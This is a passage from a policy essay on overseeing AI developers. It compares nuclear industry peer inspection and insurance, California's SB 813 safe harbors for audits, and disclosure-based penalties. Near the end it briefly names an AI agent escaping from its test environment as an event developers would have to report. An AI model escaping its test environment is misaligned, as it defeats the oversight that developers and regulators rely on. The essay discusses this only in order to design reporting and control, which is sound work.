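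For catastrophic risks, starting gently could be a serious mistake, because the first violation might cause the disaster. A regulator could still begin with persuasion, but it should be able to delay the release while discussions continue. American state laws don't give regulators that power, and the only penalties they provide beyond warnings are small fines. Braithwaite's theory predicts that persuasion will work poorly under those laws, because companies have little to fear if it fails.

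### Inspectors and insurers in nuclear power

The US nuclear industry has combined outside review with financial pressure for more than four decades. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

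When the commission wrote, a team of about 20 people inspected each plant every two years, studying its data for two weeks and then spending two weeks on site. About a third of the team were permanent INPO staff, and most of the others were on loan from the industry, always from companies other than the plant's own. This arrangement is promising for catching normalization because an engineer from another plant understands the work but has not got used to the faults of the plant being inspected.

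INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president privately revealed the grades to the industry's chief executives. The head of a company with a plant graded 4 had to explain the grade to the others immediately, and a 5 led to a shutdown.

The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned insurer, could see them and charged less for top-rated plants. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage, and the federal regulator, the NRC, requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. Pressure from insurers works under both explanations. If an AI insurer charged $100 million a year for the best grade and $160 million for a mediocre one, a mediocre developer could justify spending up to $60 million a year to earn the best grade, even if its staff saw no danger.

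INPO also needed a government regulator that could close a plant, as its experience at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania shows. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, including workers asleep on the job. They sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the company's response did not satisfy them. INPO's concerns eventually prompted the NRC to shut the plant. The system eventually worked. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for reopening the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the inspectors began reporting problems.

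The commission concluded that INPO appeared to have made the industry safer. Emergency reactor shutdowns had become much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. But there was no comparison group, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The public never sees INPO's grades, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some inspections as too lenient and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

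Self-policing has failed badly where government oversight was weak. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

INPO would be hard to copy for AI. Nuclear companies knew that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, whereas an AI developer might hope to win customers from a rival in trouble. Developers would also hesitate to let a competitor's engineers study an unreleased model. The reviewers would probably have to come from independent organisations, which may have blind spots too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that evaluators and developers' staff move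 in the same circles and risk becoming a "monoculture". A reviewer from another company may accept a danger that everyone in the field has come to accept.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers damage to the owner's plant, not harm to the public. A premium based on an AI developer's own losses would leave out most of the damage from a catastrophe, so an equivalent scheme for AI would have to cover other people's losses.

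### Safe harbors and weak audits

Insurers can reward a good audit with a lower premium, and legislators can reward it with a safe harbor, a rule that reduces or removes liability for a developer that meets a stated condition. Several recent proposals would have developers checked by independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Supporters of safe harbors hope that legal protection will persuade developers to submit to such checks voluntarily.

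California's SB 813 began as one of the most generous of these proposals. Legislators weakened its protection until little remained, as the table shows.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do for a developer in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat any claim for injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence showed otherwise |
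| Enacted September 2026 | Count as relevant, without deciding the case |

Suppose a release has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and a $20 million precaution would cut that chance to 1 percent. A developer that skips the precaution expects to pay $50 million in damages. A developer that takes it might still expect to pay $5 million in damages, because courts would wrongly find it negligent in half the cases where harm occurs, so its total cost is $25 million. If a safe harbor gives it complete protection in return for a $2 million audit, its total cost falls to $22 million, which rewards it for being careful.

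But this works only if the auditor insists on the precaution. If a weak auditor certifies the model without it, the developer pays only the $2 million for the audit. It saves $20 million by skipping the precaution, and the public bears the full $50 million of expected harm. Under the May 2025 version, victims could have tried to overturn the presumption. The developer would then have bought the precaution only if it thought a victim had more than a 40 percent chance of succeeding.

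The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) raised the same objection to the original bill. It warned that companies using a certified system would have a reason not to look for dangers, since nobody could then prove that they had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers would also compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. The committee's criticism was right, because the original bill would have removed most of the deterrence that liability provides and left safety to auditors whom the developers could choose.

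The enacted law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) is much safer. A court can give a careless audit little weight, so a developer still has to worry about the harm itself. But developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the legal benefit of doing so is now small. The law refers only to "the fact that an audit has been performed", so judges will have to decide how much the auditor's findings matter. They should give an unfavourable report at least as much weight as a favourable one.

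According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut's pilot scheme lets verified companies obtain "evidentiary support" for civil cases. A federal draft from June 2026 would protect IVOs from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might attract more auditors, which the field badly needs, but an auditor that cannot be sued for negligence has less reason to be thorough. If a state also gave developers strong protection, victims of a bad audit might have nobody to sue.

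Timing is another problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which industry groups, arguing against a bill on auditors, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had a point, and it would be reckless to let a certificate decide lawsuits before the profession that issues it has agreed on standards.

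Kalkar and colleagues suggest two rules that would make any safe harbor less risky. An IVO's finding should apply only to the version and use it examined, so protection would lapse when the developer changed the model. An IVO should also be able to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer could avoid failing by withholding records the auditor needed. Kalkar and colleagues quote a survey that describes an audit without those records as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

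### Making concealment the expensive choice

Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbor that protects disclosure. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it would face a smaller penalty or none. They would exclude certain serious cases and cases involving bad faith.

An AI law could combine this idea with the aviation rules. It should list the events that developers must report within ten days, such as an agent escaping from its test environment, so that reporting does not depend on whether staff think an event is harmless. A developer that reported an event on time would pay no fine for it. One that knowingly left it out or lied about it would face a fine larger than the value of the release. An honest omission would bring a warning first and a fine if it happened again.

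This approach deters less, because a developer could take a known risk, report the result and avoid the fine. Suppose the narrower penalties prevent 50 percent of calculating developers' bad releases instead of 60, and 5 percent of normalizing developers' instead of 10. In return, staff keep talking, and review keeps nine-tenths of its effect on normalizing developers. Together, review and these penalties would prevent 56 percent of normalizing developers' bad releases and 60 percent of calculating developers'. The average is 58 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for broad penalties that silence staff. Broad penalties would do better if normalization caused fewer than about 29 percent of bad releases.

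Victims should keep their right to compensation. Reporting to ASRS does not protect a pilot after an accident, and a developer that reported a danger but released the model anyway should still pay for the harm. This liability also limits how much a calculating developer can gain by confessing.

Courts and insurers should see an auditor's test results and conclusions, whether or not they help the developer. Letting victims' lawyers read interviews with staff may discourage other engineers from talking, as in Denmark, but keeping the interviews secret may deprive victims of the best evidence of what the company knew. A reasonable compromise would keep interviews confidential unless they reveal a crime or deliberate deception. Strict liability would make this easier to accept, because victims would need that evidence less.

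Developers might also try to gain protection by reporting everything, burying one alarming test result among 10,000 trivial ones and later claiming that they had told the regulator. The protection should therefore cover only facts that the developer described clearly, and the developer should have to say which reports its own staff considered most serious. An internal message ranking the dangers differently would then be good evidence of concealment.
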